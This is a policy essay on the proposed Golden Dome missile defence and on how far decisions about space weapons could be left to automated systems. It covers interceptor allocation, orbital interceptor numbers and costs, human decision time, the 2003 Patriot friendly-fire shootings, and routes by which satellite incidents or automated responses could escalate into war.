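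In practice the problem is more manageable. When all the interceptors are equally good against any given missile, assigning them one at a time, each to the missile where it lowers the total most, gives the best answer. In the example, the first two interceptors go to different missiles and each lower the total by 0.6, and the third lowers it by 0.24 whichever missile it goes to. The problem is harder when interceptors differ in which missiles they can reach. For such cases, *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) cites an exact method that solves large problems in seconds. Methods like this rule out whole groups of assignments at once. This step requires software, but not necessarily AI.

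The answer is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and estimating them is where AI could do the most good or the most harm. Suppose one of the two objects is a warhead and the other a decoy. If the defence cannot tell which is which, splitting the interceptors two and one lets through 0.28 warheads on average. If a classifier gives the first object more than about an 86 per cent chance of being the warhead, sending all three interceptors at it is better. At 90 per cent, this lets through an average of 0.16 warheads. But if the attacker has fooled the classifier and the true chance is still 50 per cent, it lets through 0.53, almost twice as many as the split.

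The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently of one another. In November 2017 a Saudi Patriot battery fired five interceptors at one Houthi missile, but the warhead flew over them all and exploded at Riyadh's airport. If each interceptor had an independent 60 per cent chance of hitting, all five would miss only about 1 per cent of the time. Either the true chance was much lower or the interceptors failed for a shared reason, such as an error in locating the warhead.

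A defence does better if it can fire, check the results and fire again. In the example, it could send one interceptor at each missile and keep the third for a survivor. That cuts the expected number of missiles getting through from 0.56 to about 0.42 without any new hardware. But it takes time, and a defence that tries to hit missiles in their first few minutes of flight has almost none to spare. Holding interceptors back also matters when the attacker's weapons are cheap. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that American warships in the Red Sea stopped hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets.

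### Golden Dome as it stands

President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, first called "Iron Dome for America" and now Golden Dome, on 27 January 2025. The order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, described a much smaller first stage. By 2028 it is to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order a response. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, describes as not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons and quantum systems.

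The first stage mostly connects weapons the armed forces already own. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 44 ground-based long-range interceptors, eight batteries of THAAD, which attacks shorter-range missiles late in flight, and 15 battalions of Patriot, which defends smaller areas.

Golden Dome's most disputed part is the plan for interceptors in orbit. The Space Force has awarded agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies to develop prototypes: Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, General Dynamics Mission Systems, GITAI, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Quindar, Raytheon, Sci-Tec, SpaceX, True Anomaly and Turion Space. They compete for prizes by passing four tests, or gates, which Guetlein described in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026):

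| Gate | What a company must do |
| :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Complete a design and test its components |
| 2 | Build something that can go into space |
| 3 | Prove that it works in space |
| 4 | Prove that it works as part of Golden Dome |

The second gate will require companies to launch interceptors to a set point in space, Bloomberg reported. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get $40 million more. Flight tests start in 2027. The Space Force wants to show an interceptor working with the rest of Golden Dome by 2028, but ExecutiveGov, citing Bloomberg, puts the final test against a missile in flight in 2029 and purchases from 2030. The 2028 stage will therefore almost certainly rely on interceptors fired from the ground and from ships.

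In August, Guetlein said that every company looked set to continue past the first gate, though he had not yet seen the results. By the end of November, officials had dropped SpaceX, Turion and General Dynamics from the group writing software to control the armed satellites, and Booz Allen and Firefly Aerospace, which owns Sci-Tec, from the group building the technology to fire interceptors. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* attributes the cuts to weak performance at the first gate. SpaceX is still competing to build hardware and is also involved in two military satellite networks and other Golden Dome software, so much of the system could come to depend on one supplier.

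### What officials want AI to do

Guetlein told the August conference that AI would mainly combine data from military, commercial, allied and civil sensors. Aegis warships, THAAD and Patriot each have their own radars and interceptors, and he wants them to work as one system. That system must then choose the best weapon for each threat, fire it and check whether it worked, all of which, he said, "requires a bunch of artificial intelligence". Commanders could set the degree of automation anywhere "from none to fully automated", but Gopalaswamy and Dant object that he has not settled who would choose the setting.

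He did not specify which kind of AI he meant. Ordinary optimisation can assign interceptors, while machine learning is better suited to recognising objects in data from many different sensors. A language model could summarise the situation for commanders, but he said nothing to suggest that one would assign the interceptors.

Connecting everything also makes the defence depend on those connections, and a good design has to limit that dependence. *Cost estimate for Golden Dome missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a hypothetical system in which each layer of interceptors could work alone if it lost contact with national command. Without that contact, software in each layer would have to assign its own interceptors without knowing what the other layers were doing, and two layers might fire at the same missile while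 another missile got through.

### How many interceptors orbit requires

An interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time too far from any given launch site to stop a missile, so the defence needs enough of them for one to be within reach at every moment. For a single Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society puts the minimum at about 400 interceptors in orbit. If an attacker launches several missiles at least 200 seconds apart, fresh interceptors move into position between launches, but a faster salvo needs a separate interceptor within reach for each missile.

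| Attack | Interceptors needed, firing at once | Interceptors needed, with 30 seconds to decide |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises steeply as the time available to reach the missile shrinks. An interceptor has 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. Allowing for the time it needs to get up to speed, it travels about half as far in the shorter window, so it covers about a quarter of the area and the defence needs about four times as many. Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire uses up a much larger share of the shorter window. Against ten Hwasong-18s, allowing that time for a human decision requires 20,000 more interceptors.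 At the $22 million apiece that CBO assumes for a somewhat different design, they would add about $440 billion. Cost therefore pushes designers towards automatic firing, even if nobody wants it for its own sake.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the defence leaves Alaska and the northern cities unprotected. More recently, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimated in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and the type of interceptor. They add that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

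### What it might cost

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026, CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but for a different system. The Pentagon had not published its design, so CBO priced one of its own that would do broadly what the president's order asked for. The largest item is 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

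The slight air resistance at 300 to 500 km would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy nearly 1,600 replacements a year. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion. Even the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, close to Guetlein's entire ten-year figure. Either he plans something much smaller, or other military budgets will pay for part of it, as CBO suggests. Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to David Mosher, CBO's director of national security analysis.

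Funding may limit the schedule before engineering problems do. El Cronista reports that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Trump has asked for another $18 billion for the 2027 budget year, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, has indicated that the money is unlikely to come.

### What supporters reply

Supporters' first point is that it helps to hit a missile early. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* argues that one interceptor can destroy several warheads in the boost phase, before the missile releases them and any decoys. Lockheed is competing for the contract, but the physics is sound. The American Physical Society agrees that a boost-phase defence avoids some of the decoys that hamper later defences. But it lists other countermeasures that would remain, including decoy rockets, evasive manoeuvres and simultaneous launches, and estimates that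 matching each extra missile could cost the defence about 1,000 times what the missile costs the attacker.

That ratio might improve if satellites became much cheaper. The physicists acknowledge that commercial companies have cut launch prices about twentyfold, and that SpaceX planned to build and launch 12,000 Starlink satellites for roughly $10 billion, or less than $1 million each. Cheaper launches alone would help little, because CBO already assumes a very low launch price and finds that launches make up under 5 per cent of the cost of the orbital layer. Interceptors would have to be mass-produced almost as cheaply as Starlink satellites, and the physicists know of no American defence purchase that has achieved such savings across a whole system. Interceptors would also need to be more reliable than satellites in a network that can lose a few without much harm.

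Guetlein says orbital interceptors work physically, but whether they are affordable and scalable is still an open question. He says he will not ask for mass production until companies have answered both questions at the gates. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls a layered defence with interceptors in orbit "achievable today". The public flight record does not yet support that claim. The only publicly known attempt to hit a missile from orbit is a Chinese test in October 2026, and The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) reports that its outcome is unclear.

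Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, defends the programme, arguing that better early warning and shared command software would help American forces even if the full system is never built (MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*). A partial defence might also make an enemy doubt that a small attack would succeed. The American Physical Society's study mentions such benefits but does not assess them, so it cannot settle whether a partial defence is worth having.

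Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, including its orbital interceptors, but think the government has neglected its hardest part. They say the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but its awards include no rule connecting the two and no test of such a rule. The November cuts suggest this criticism is somewhat too harsh, since one group in the competition is writing control software. But the government has not published the rules that software will follow, such as when to fire at an object that might be debris.

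## Must decisions in space be left to machines?

Some officials and writers think software will have to make many decisions in space because people are too slow. Whether they are right depends on the threat. A satellite usually needs hours or days to approach another, which gives the other's owner time to look, argue and decide. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and a defence designed to hit it during that time leaves a person about half a minute to decide.

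### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation make three claims: threats close too quickly, radio links fail, and there are too many objects for people to handle.

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 article in The Space Review, opens with an imagined American early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. It detects a hostile craft closing in and has "mere seconds" to dodge or defend itself. According to the article, the radio delay and getting approval through the chain of command would take longer than that, so a machine must decide. Jamming would keep a human order from arriving at all.

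The claim about numbers comes mostly from missile defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that a hypersonic attack could produce thousands of tracks and leave commanders too little time to deal with them. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, goes further and wants command systems that decide without human input, according to Sherman (2025) in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*. La Nación reports in *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds.

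An interceptor does need reactions that fast in its last moments, when it may close on its target at 10 metres per millisecond, and nobody proposes that a person should steer it. The dispute is about the earlier decision to fire.

### Light is fast enough

Light delay does not force anyone to hand that decision to a machine. A radio signal travels at about 300,000 km per second, so it takes 0.24 seconds to cover the roughly 71,600 km to a geostationary satellite and back, about as long as a person takes to react to a flash of light. Light delay matters for a Mars probe, because a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way.

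The "mere seconds" are also doubtful. A satellite in a slightly lower orbit goes round faster than one above it, and on each orbit it gains about

3π × (difference in altitude)

An intruder 10 km below the geostationary belt gains about 94 km a day, or 1.1 metres per second, on a target in the belt, so it needs about 25 hours to draw level if it starts 100 km behind. An attacker who uses more fuel can arrive faster. A craft that climbs from low orbit by the route that uses the least fuel takes about five hours and meets its target at roughly 1.5 km per second. It covers the last 15 km in ten seconds, so the target has only seconds to react if nobody noticed the craft during the climb. Against such a craft, better tracking would help more than a faster decision.

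A machine that started responding ten seconds before impact could do little to avoid it. For example, ten seconds of thrust from a 450-newton engine would move a three-tonne satellite about 7.5 metres, less than the span of a large satellite's solar panels. If an operator changed the satellite's speed by just one metre per second an hour before the encounter, it would be about 3.6 km from where the attacker expected it.

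Some threats arrive without warning. A laser aimed at a camera reaches it at the speed of light, so a satellite that has to wait for permission to close its shutter may lose the sensor.

### When nobody can reach the satellite

Satellites in low orbit are out of contact most of the time, which is a more serious problem than light delay. At 500 km, a satellite takes about 94 minutes to circle the Earth and is above a given ground station's horizon for at most 11 or 12 of them. Its operators then wait more than 80 minutes for the next pass, or hours if the Earth's rotation makes later orbits miss the station.

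These gaps matter little while an intruder is still manoeuvring into place. In the example from *Maneuvering in Space*, a craft at 400 km takes about 20 hours to drift half an orbit along. It circles the planet 13 times in that period, so an operator with several stations would get many chances to respond. But on the final approach, an intruder closing from 1 km at one metre per second arrives in 17 minutes, well within a single gap. Operators can shorten the gaps with more stations or with relay satellites, which NASA has used since the 1980s. They can also leave a standing order, such as "move away if anything comes within 2 km while we are out of contact".

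Jamming is harder to plan for, since the enemy decides how long it lasts. It is a strong reason to give a satellite instructions to follow when it loses contact, but what those instructions should allow is a separate question. The Space Review groups evasion with "defensive countermeasures", although moving away needs much less justification than disabling someone else's craft. If a satellite is allowed to use a weapon once it loses contact, an enemy can also choose when that happens by jamming the link.

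### Too many decisions for too few people

A large number of decisions rules out human control only when there is also a deadline. Starlink's satellites together make about 1,140 avoidance manoeuvres a day. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, the work would take 95 hours a day, or about 12 people on eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could easily afford that. Leaving the job to software still makes sense, because most of the checks would be dull and an unnecessary manoeuvre uses only a little fuel.

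In a missile attack, one officer with ten minutes to review 1,000 tracks would have 0.6 seconds for each. A hundred officers would have a minute for each track, but working separately, they would keep assigning the same interceptors to different missiles. The best choice for one missile depends on the choices for all the others, so software has to draw up the plan. A commander could still approve the whole plan in a single decision.

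The first stage of Golden Dome is meant for small attacks, so it should not face thousands of tracks. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that it could largely consist of the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska with some additions. The missiles they target coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Decoys would add tracks, but an officer would still have minutes to decide about a handful of missiles. The argument that there are too many tracks for people to handle applies mainly to the full system planned for 2035.

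### A shot that lasts minutes

People have the least time when the defence tries to hit a missile in its boost phase. Lamb (2026), in *Golden Dome*, a set of lecture slides by the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's missile defence study, breaks the task into steps:

| Step | Time |
| :--- | ---: |
| Detect the launch | 30 s |
| Compute the first part of the path | 15 s |
| Work out what kind of rocket it is, and whether it is a test or an attack | 30 s |
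| Fly to the missile and hit it | 45–75 s |
| **Total** | **120–150 s** |

Lamb estimates that a North Korean Hwasong-18 has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle and 137 seconds to reach Fairbanks, Alaska. The defence of Seattle therefore has 8 to 38 seconds to spare, and the defence of Fairbanks may fail even if nothing goes wrong. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast might need to burn for only 100 seconds. That would leave an interceptor 25 seconds to reach it, which Lamb calls a practical impossibility.

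A person could contribute only during the 30 seconds that the American Physical Society (APS) calls decision time. This is when the defence checks whether the detection is a long-range missile, some other rocket or a trick, and whether its own systems are working properly. A mistake could be grave, and a satellite launch could be confused with a missile because both begin with a bright plume and a rocket climbing fast.

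Designers can buy a person more time, but the price rises steeply. In the APS study, an orbital interceptor accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km per second. It takes about 40 seconds to reach full speed, so in *t* seconds it covers roughly

distance ≈ 4 × (t − 20) km

Since coverage grows with the square of this distance, the table scales up the study's 1,600 interceptors for a single Hwasong-18 accordingly.

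| Time to decide | Flight time left | Approximate reach | Interceptors, by this formula | Interceptors, in the study |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 s | 120 s | 400 km | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 s | 90 s | 280 km | 3,300 | 3,600 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 160 km | 10,000 | not given |

The formula is crude and gives a slightly low figure at 30 seconds, so allowing a full minute for a human decision would probably require more than 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile. In 30 seconds, an alert officer can read a recommendation and press a button but hardly has time to find out that the recommendation is wrong.

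AI could recover some of that time. The APS study mentions that better sensors and machine learning might speed up the estimate of a missile's path, though nobody has yet measured by how much. A programme could use the saved seconds for human judgement, or it could use them to buy fewer interceptors, which would save billions of dollars.

Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the end of the Cold War, would have put each interceptor in a satellite with its own sensor for spotting launches, according to Stein and colleagues. The interceptors would not have needed a separate layer of satellites to tell them where to look. Removing such a layer saves seconds, but it also removes a point at which someone could compare the warning with other evidence.

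The boost-phase problem may never arise, because Guetlein has told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable (Defense One, 2026). The Space Force also wants its orbital interceptors to hit missiles later in flight. That would give people more time, but as Lamb points out, it would bring back the problem of telling warheads from decoys.

### Who moves the slider

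On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that command of Golden Dome could stay "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with software taking over more of the work as threats speed up.

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept this but find it incomplete. They compare it to a slider and ask who moves it. Someone has to judge whether the threat has accelerated and decide which shots the system may take alone, which it must refuse, and how it should treat a track that could be either a launch or debris. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider and exploit it. Gopalaswamy and Dant regard these as questions of authority as much as engineering, and note that nuclear commanders have spent 70 years answering similar ones through doctrine and law.

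The short boost phase strengthens this point. Nobody has time to move the slider after a launch, because the chance to hit the missile in its boost phase is gone within three minutes. In a surprise peacetime attack, the defence would therefore still be waiting for approval. The government can accept that weakness and switch the boost-phase layer to automatic only in a crisis, or it can leave that layer automatic all the time, in which case "100% human-in-the-loop" would not be true of it. If the government waits for a crisis, the officer who switches the layer to automatic makes the most important decision, and may have hours or days to think about it.

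Predelegation means that a leader gives a person or machine permission to act later if set conditions are met. The practice is older than military AI. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him. Those commanders could still doubt a report or wait for a second one, whereas software will apply its conditions exactly as written, even in cases the writer never imagined.

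### Defences that already act alone

Israel automates its public missile warnings. When a radar detects an incoming missile, the Home Front Command's system can sound the alarm within seconds without human approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant present this as a model for Golden Dome because officials wrote the rules in advance and tested them against thousands of real launches. The method is a good model, but a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a while, whereas hitting the wrong rocket cannot be undone. Golden Dome's rules also cannot be tested against thousands of real nuclear attacks.

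Warships have gone further in automating decisions, for reasons much like those in orbit. An anti-ship missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second comes over a ship's horizon about 28 km away, some 90 seconds before impact. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is the last line of defence on many ships, can search, track and fire by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. The crew makes its decision earlier, when it judges that an attack is likely and that no friendly aircraft are close.

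Having a person in the loop does not guarantee a better result, because badly designed displays can mislead people who have full authority to decide. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four cases, links this and other military accidents to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

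### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failure of delegated defence happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British inquiry found that the battery's software had misclassified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers accepted the classification. Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery's radar. The following week, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

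A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated from August 2003 to June 2004. MIT Technology Review quotes its findings that the Patriots' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly". The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking those aircraft and could have told them to hold fire.

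Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army had set up the batteries for the heavy missile attacks it expected, which would have left no time for slower methods. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days of major combat, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong, even though it was right about 99.99 per cent of the friendly flights. This calculation is only an illustration, since not every sortie passed near a Patriot, but it shows why a rule that is sensible under heavy attack can be deadly when attacks are rare.

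Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the soldiers' side of the problem. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes how the lab's team read the records, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train. Vane had worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". He described the job, as quoted in Breaking Defense, as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". A crew that watches software get things right all day has good reason to trust it but gets little practice at noticing its mistakes.

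John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's later effort to improve vigilance, wrote up the lessons for CNAS, a Washington think tank. His account describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested a simpler remedy in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when the coalition controlled the air and almost any plane had to be its own. A commander could have written a ban on firing at aircraft into the rules before the war started, and operators would not have needed to decide any faster.

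For orbital interceptors, harmless launches would outnumber attacks by even more. Rockets carry satellites into orbit more than 250 times a year, and no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another from across the world. If software mistook one space launch in 1,000 for an attack, a defence left on automatic all year would fire at a harmless rocket about once every four years. If it were on automatic for only five days a year, it would do so about once in 300 years. The real rate could be much lower, because most countries announce launches in advance, though in a crisis both people and software may be more likely to mistake a launch for an attack. Either way, limiting automatic operation to five days a year cuts the risk of a mistake about as much as making the software 70 times more accurate.

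The armed forces are also trying to help people decide faster without replacing them. In a two-week experiment in Las Vegas, AI tools prepared options for Air Force and Space Force officers. Siegel reports in *In the Seat* that Colonel John Ohlund wants computers to work through every possible effect and give the commander a "menu of decisions". This suits situations in which a person has minutes to decide, such as when a few warheads are coasting through space. But the commander may miss options the software leaves out, and the Patriot crews show how easily people under pressure accept what is on the screen.

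### Moving away, shooting back and shooting first

The case for delegation is strongest for self-protection. If a satellite changes its orbit or closes a shutter by mistake, it wastes fuel or loses some pictures, with little harm to anyone else. Its owner should still set limits, because an enemy who knew that an early-warning satellite always moved away from approaching spacecraft could force it out of position just by sending one near it.

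Defence means destroying something another party has launched, so a mistake is irreversible and may kill people, as it did over Kuwait. The need for speed alone therefore does not justify automation. The defender also needs a target that software can reliably recognise, and a place and period in which nearly everything that looks like the target is one. Ships under missile attack often meet these conditions, but an orbital defence watching every launch on Earth in peacetime does not.

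Speed is almost no reason to let a machine decide to attack, because the attacker chooses the moment and can wait for human approval. The usual exception is a target that may soon disappear, such as a missile on a truck, but letting it escape is normally less dangerous than starting a war by mistake. In orbit, software may end up deciding what counts as defence and what counts as attack, because an interceptor that can reach a missile while its engines are burning can also hit a satellite. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States already has weapons in orbit "capable of defending the joint force". He did not say whether they may fire first, or who would have to approve it.

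## How could autonomous systems in space start or widen a war?

Armed satellites and satellites that shadow others are in orbit, but no public evidence shows how autonomous they are. A misread approach by another satellite, a blinded satellite or a false alarm could lead to war even with no AI involved. Automation matters most where it removes a pause in which someone would have waited or doubted the evidence.

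### Weapons and shadows in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink broke decades of American silence by saying that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". When an interviewer asked what they could do, he replied that the phrase was "very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks counterspace weapons (any means of disabling, disrupting or destroying space systems), suggested that he might mean jammers, which leave no debris. *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* (Wall, 2026) reports that the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said the next day that its members "operate on-orbit weapons". China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges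 U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space*).

About six weeks later, China ran its own test. Three people familiar with it told Reuters that the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times. They did not say whether the projectile hit. Two sources said the test left no dangerous debris, but the projectile could still have hit, because a ballistic missile is not in orbit and most of its fragments would soon fall back to Earth.

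Other evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) cites two sources of its own and describes the weapon as probably not explosive. The imaging company Vantor photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 km away before and after the test and identified steerable thrusters. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, saw no clear sign of a launcher in the pictures. He also notes that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed the link.

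China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the test. It referred questions to the military and repeated that China opposes an arms race in space, according to La Opinión's *El Pentágono afirma que China probó un arma espacial* (2026). The Pentagon confirmed that China had tested a space weapon but gave no details (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). The claim that the weapon was fired at a missile therefore rests on anonymous sources.

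Outsiders know more about Russia's activity because they can track it. In late May 2026, four Russian military satellites moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a radar-imaging satellite whose maker supplies pictures to Ukraine (RUSI's *Checkmate?*). In October one of them, Kosmos-2612, spent four days close to X36, sometimes ahead of it and sometimes behind, and then moved more than 100 km away.

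Observers disagree about how close Kosmos-2612 came to the Iceye satellite. The radar-tracking company LeoLabs put the distance within 5 km (MercoPress' *A Russian satellite shadows a US one for days* (2026)). Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* gives less than 1 km. The Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek thought a few hundred metres possible but warned that the orbital data were too uncertain to tell (Geo News' *Russian military satellite stalks US spacecraft helping Ukraine* (2026)). The lowest estimate, 26 metres, comes from a monitoring service cited in The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft*. It deserves little weight because public orbital data are often wrong by hundreds of metres.

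The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell called it the first known encounter in low orbit between two working satellites without one operator's consent. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an encounter. Russian satellites came within about 30 km of one American spy satellite in 2020 and about 70 km of another in 2022, Samson said, as reported in HuffPost Greece's *«Αερομαχίες» σε τροχιά*.

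None of this required a machine to make decisions. Controllers could have commanded a few engine burns from Kosmos-2612 on each pass, or its software could have kept the distance by itself, as XSS-11's did in 2005. Shiyan-33's projectile would have needed to steer itself in the last seconds to have much chance of hitting, but a person may well have ordered the shot.

### An approach that could be an inspection or an attack

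When one satellite draws alongside another, the approach looks the same whether its owner wants to photograph the target or disable it. The target's owner, or a program acting for the owner, could conclude that an attack is coming and jam or damage the approaching satellite. That satellite's government, which perhaps wanted only pictures, could then see an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

The least certain step toward war is a satellite owner's decision to hit back, since no owner is publicly known to have done so. In October 2026, after an approach to its satellite X36, ICEYE said it was monitoring the situation, and the United States complained at the United Nations. Newsbomb's *Ο πόλεμος στο διάστημα ξεκίνησε* reports that X36 went on serving customers and that ICEYE first heard about the approach from others. A guard program set to disable anything that comes within a kilometre would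 remove this restraint.

A slow orbital approach gives days of warning, but a satellite already shadowing its target could cover the last few hundred metres while the target is out of contact with the ground. This strengthens the case for such a program. An object released by the satellite would be faster still. The Space Review reports that in July 2020 something separated from the Russian satellite Kosmos-2543 at between 140 and 186 metres per second, fast enough to cross 5 km in about half a minute. Nobody outside Russia knows whether Kosmos-2612 carries anything similar.

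Analysts read the same evidence differently. Juliana Suess, in her RUSI commentary on the May manoeuvres, thought Russia most likely wanted to intercept or jam X36's data and considered a physical attack unlikely. In October, Li (2026) warned in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that Moscow might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack. Either could be right, and a guard program would have no better evidence of intent than they had.

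### Satellites with more than one job

In 2018 James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described a second route, which he called entanglement. The American infrared satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones. In January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile attack. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has an ordinary military reason to blind them.

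The steps to nuclear danger run as follows:

1. An attacker blinds a warning satellite so that its conventional missiles can get through.
2. The victim loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack and cannot tell whether one is coming.
3. It puts its nuclear forces on higher alert, for example by sending bombers and submarines out of their bases.
4. The attacker sees these moves and takes them for preparations to strike.

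The American government has tried to deter the first step by listing attacks on warning systems, in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider a nuclear response. The least likely step is probably the move from higher alert to nuclear use. Ground radars would still be working, and a country with missile submarines at sea can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so it has little reason to launch quickly.

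Targeting software could make an attack on missile-warning satellites more likely. A program that ranks targets by how much their loss would weaken missile defence would put these satellites near the top, because it counts only the conventional effect and ignores their nuclear role. This is unusually easy to prevent, since there are few such satellites and planners can put them on a list of forbidden targets. But planners must know which satellites have nuclear duties, and governments do not always disclose this.

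Commercial satellites can widen a war in a similar way by drawing in the countries that own them. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that 38 per cent of ICEYE's data contributed directly to strikes, according to RUSI. In October 2022 a Russian official, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target (Supercluster).

Whether an attack on X36 would involve the United States depends partly on who owns the satellite, and sources disagree. According to the RUSI commentary, it does not belong to an American entity. MercoPress reports that it belongs to ICEYE's American subsidiary, and a Russian analyst quoted in The Insider called it Pentagon property. A commander could consider these conflicting accounts when judging how Washington would react, but a targeting program would use whatever its database contained.

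### Two programs answering each other

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for the same out-of-print textbook about flies. Both used pricing software. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each full round raised the price by about 27 percent, and it reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in. Each rule was sensible by itself, and neither seller had planned the result.

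Two military systems could do the same with force. If side A answers every hostile act with *a* times what it received, and side B with *b* times, then after *n* rounds

size of the response = size of the first act × (a × b)ⁿ

If each side answers with 20 per cent more force than it received, the exchange is 38 times as violent after ten rounds. If each answers with 20 per cent less, the violence falls to about 1 per cent of its original level.

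This route depends the most on automation, and its conditions are the hardest to meet. Both sides must have given machines permission to act with hostile effect, and they must be using fast weapons. An exchange of orbital manoeuvres is slow because a burn usually takes a good part of an orbit to have much effect. Ten rounds at 45 minutes each would last more than seven hours, which would give the two sides plenty of time to talk by telephone. An exchange using jamming, lasers and interceptors could go through ten rounds in minutes.

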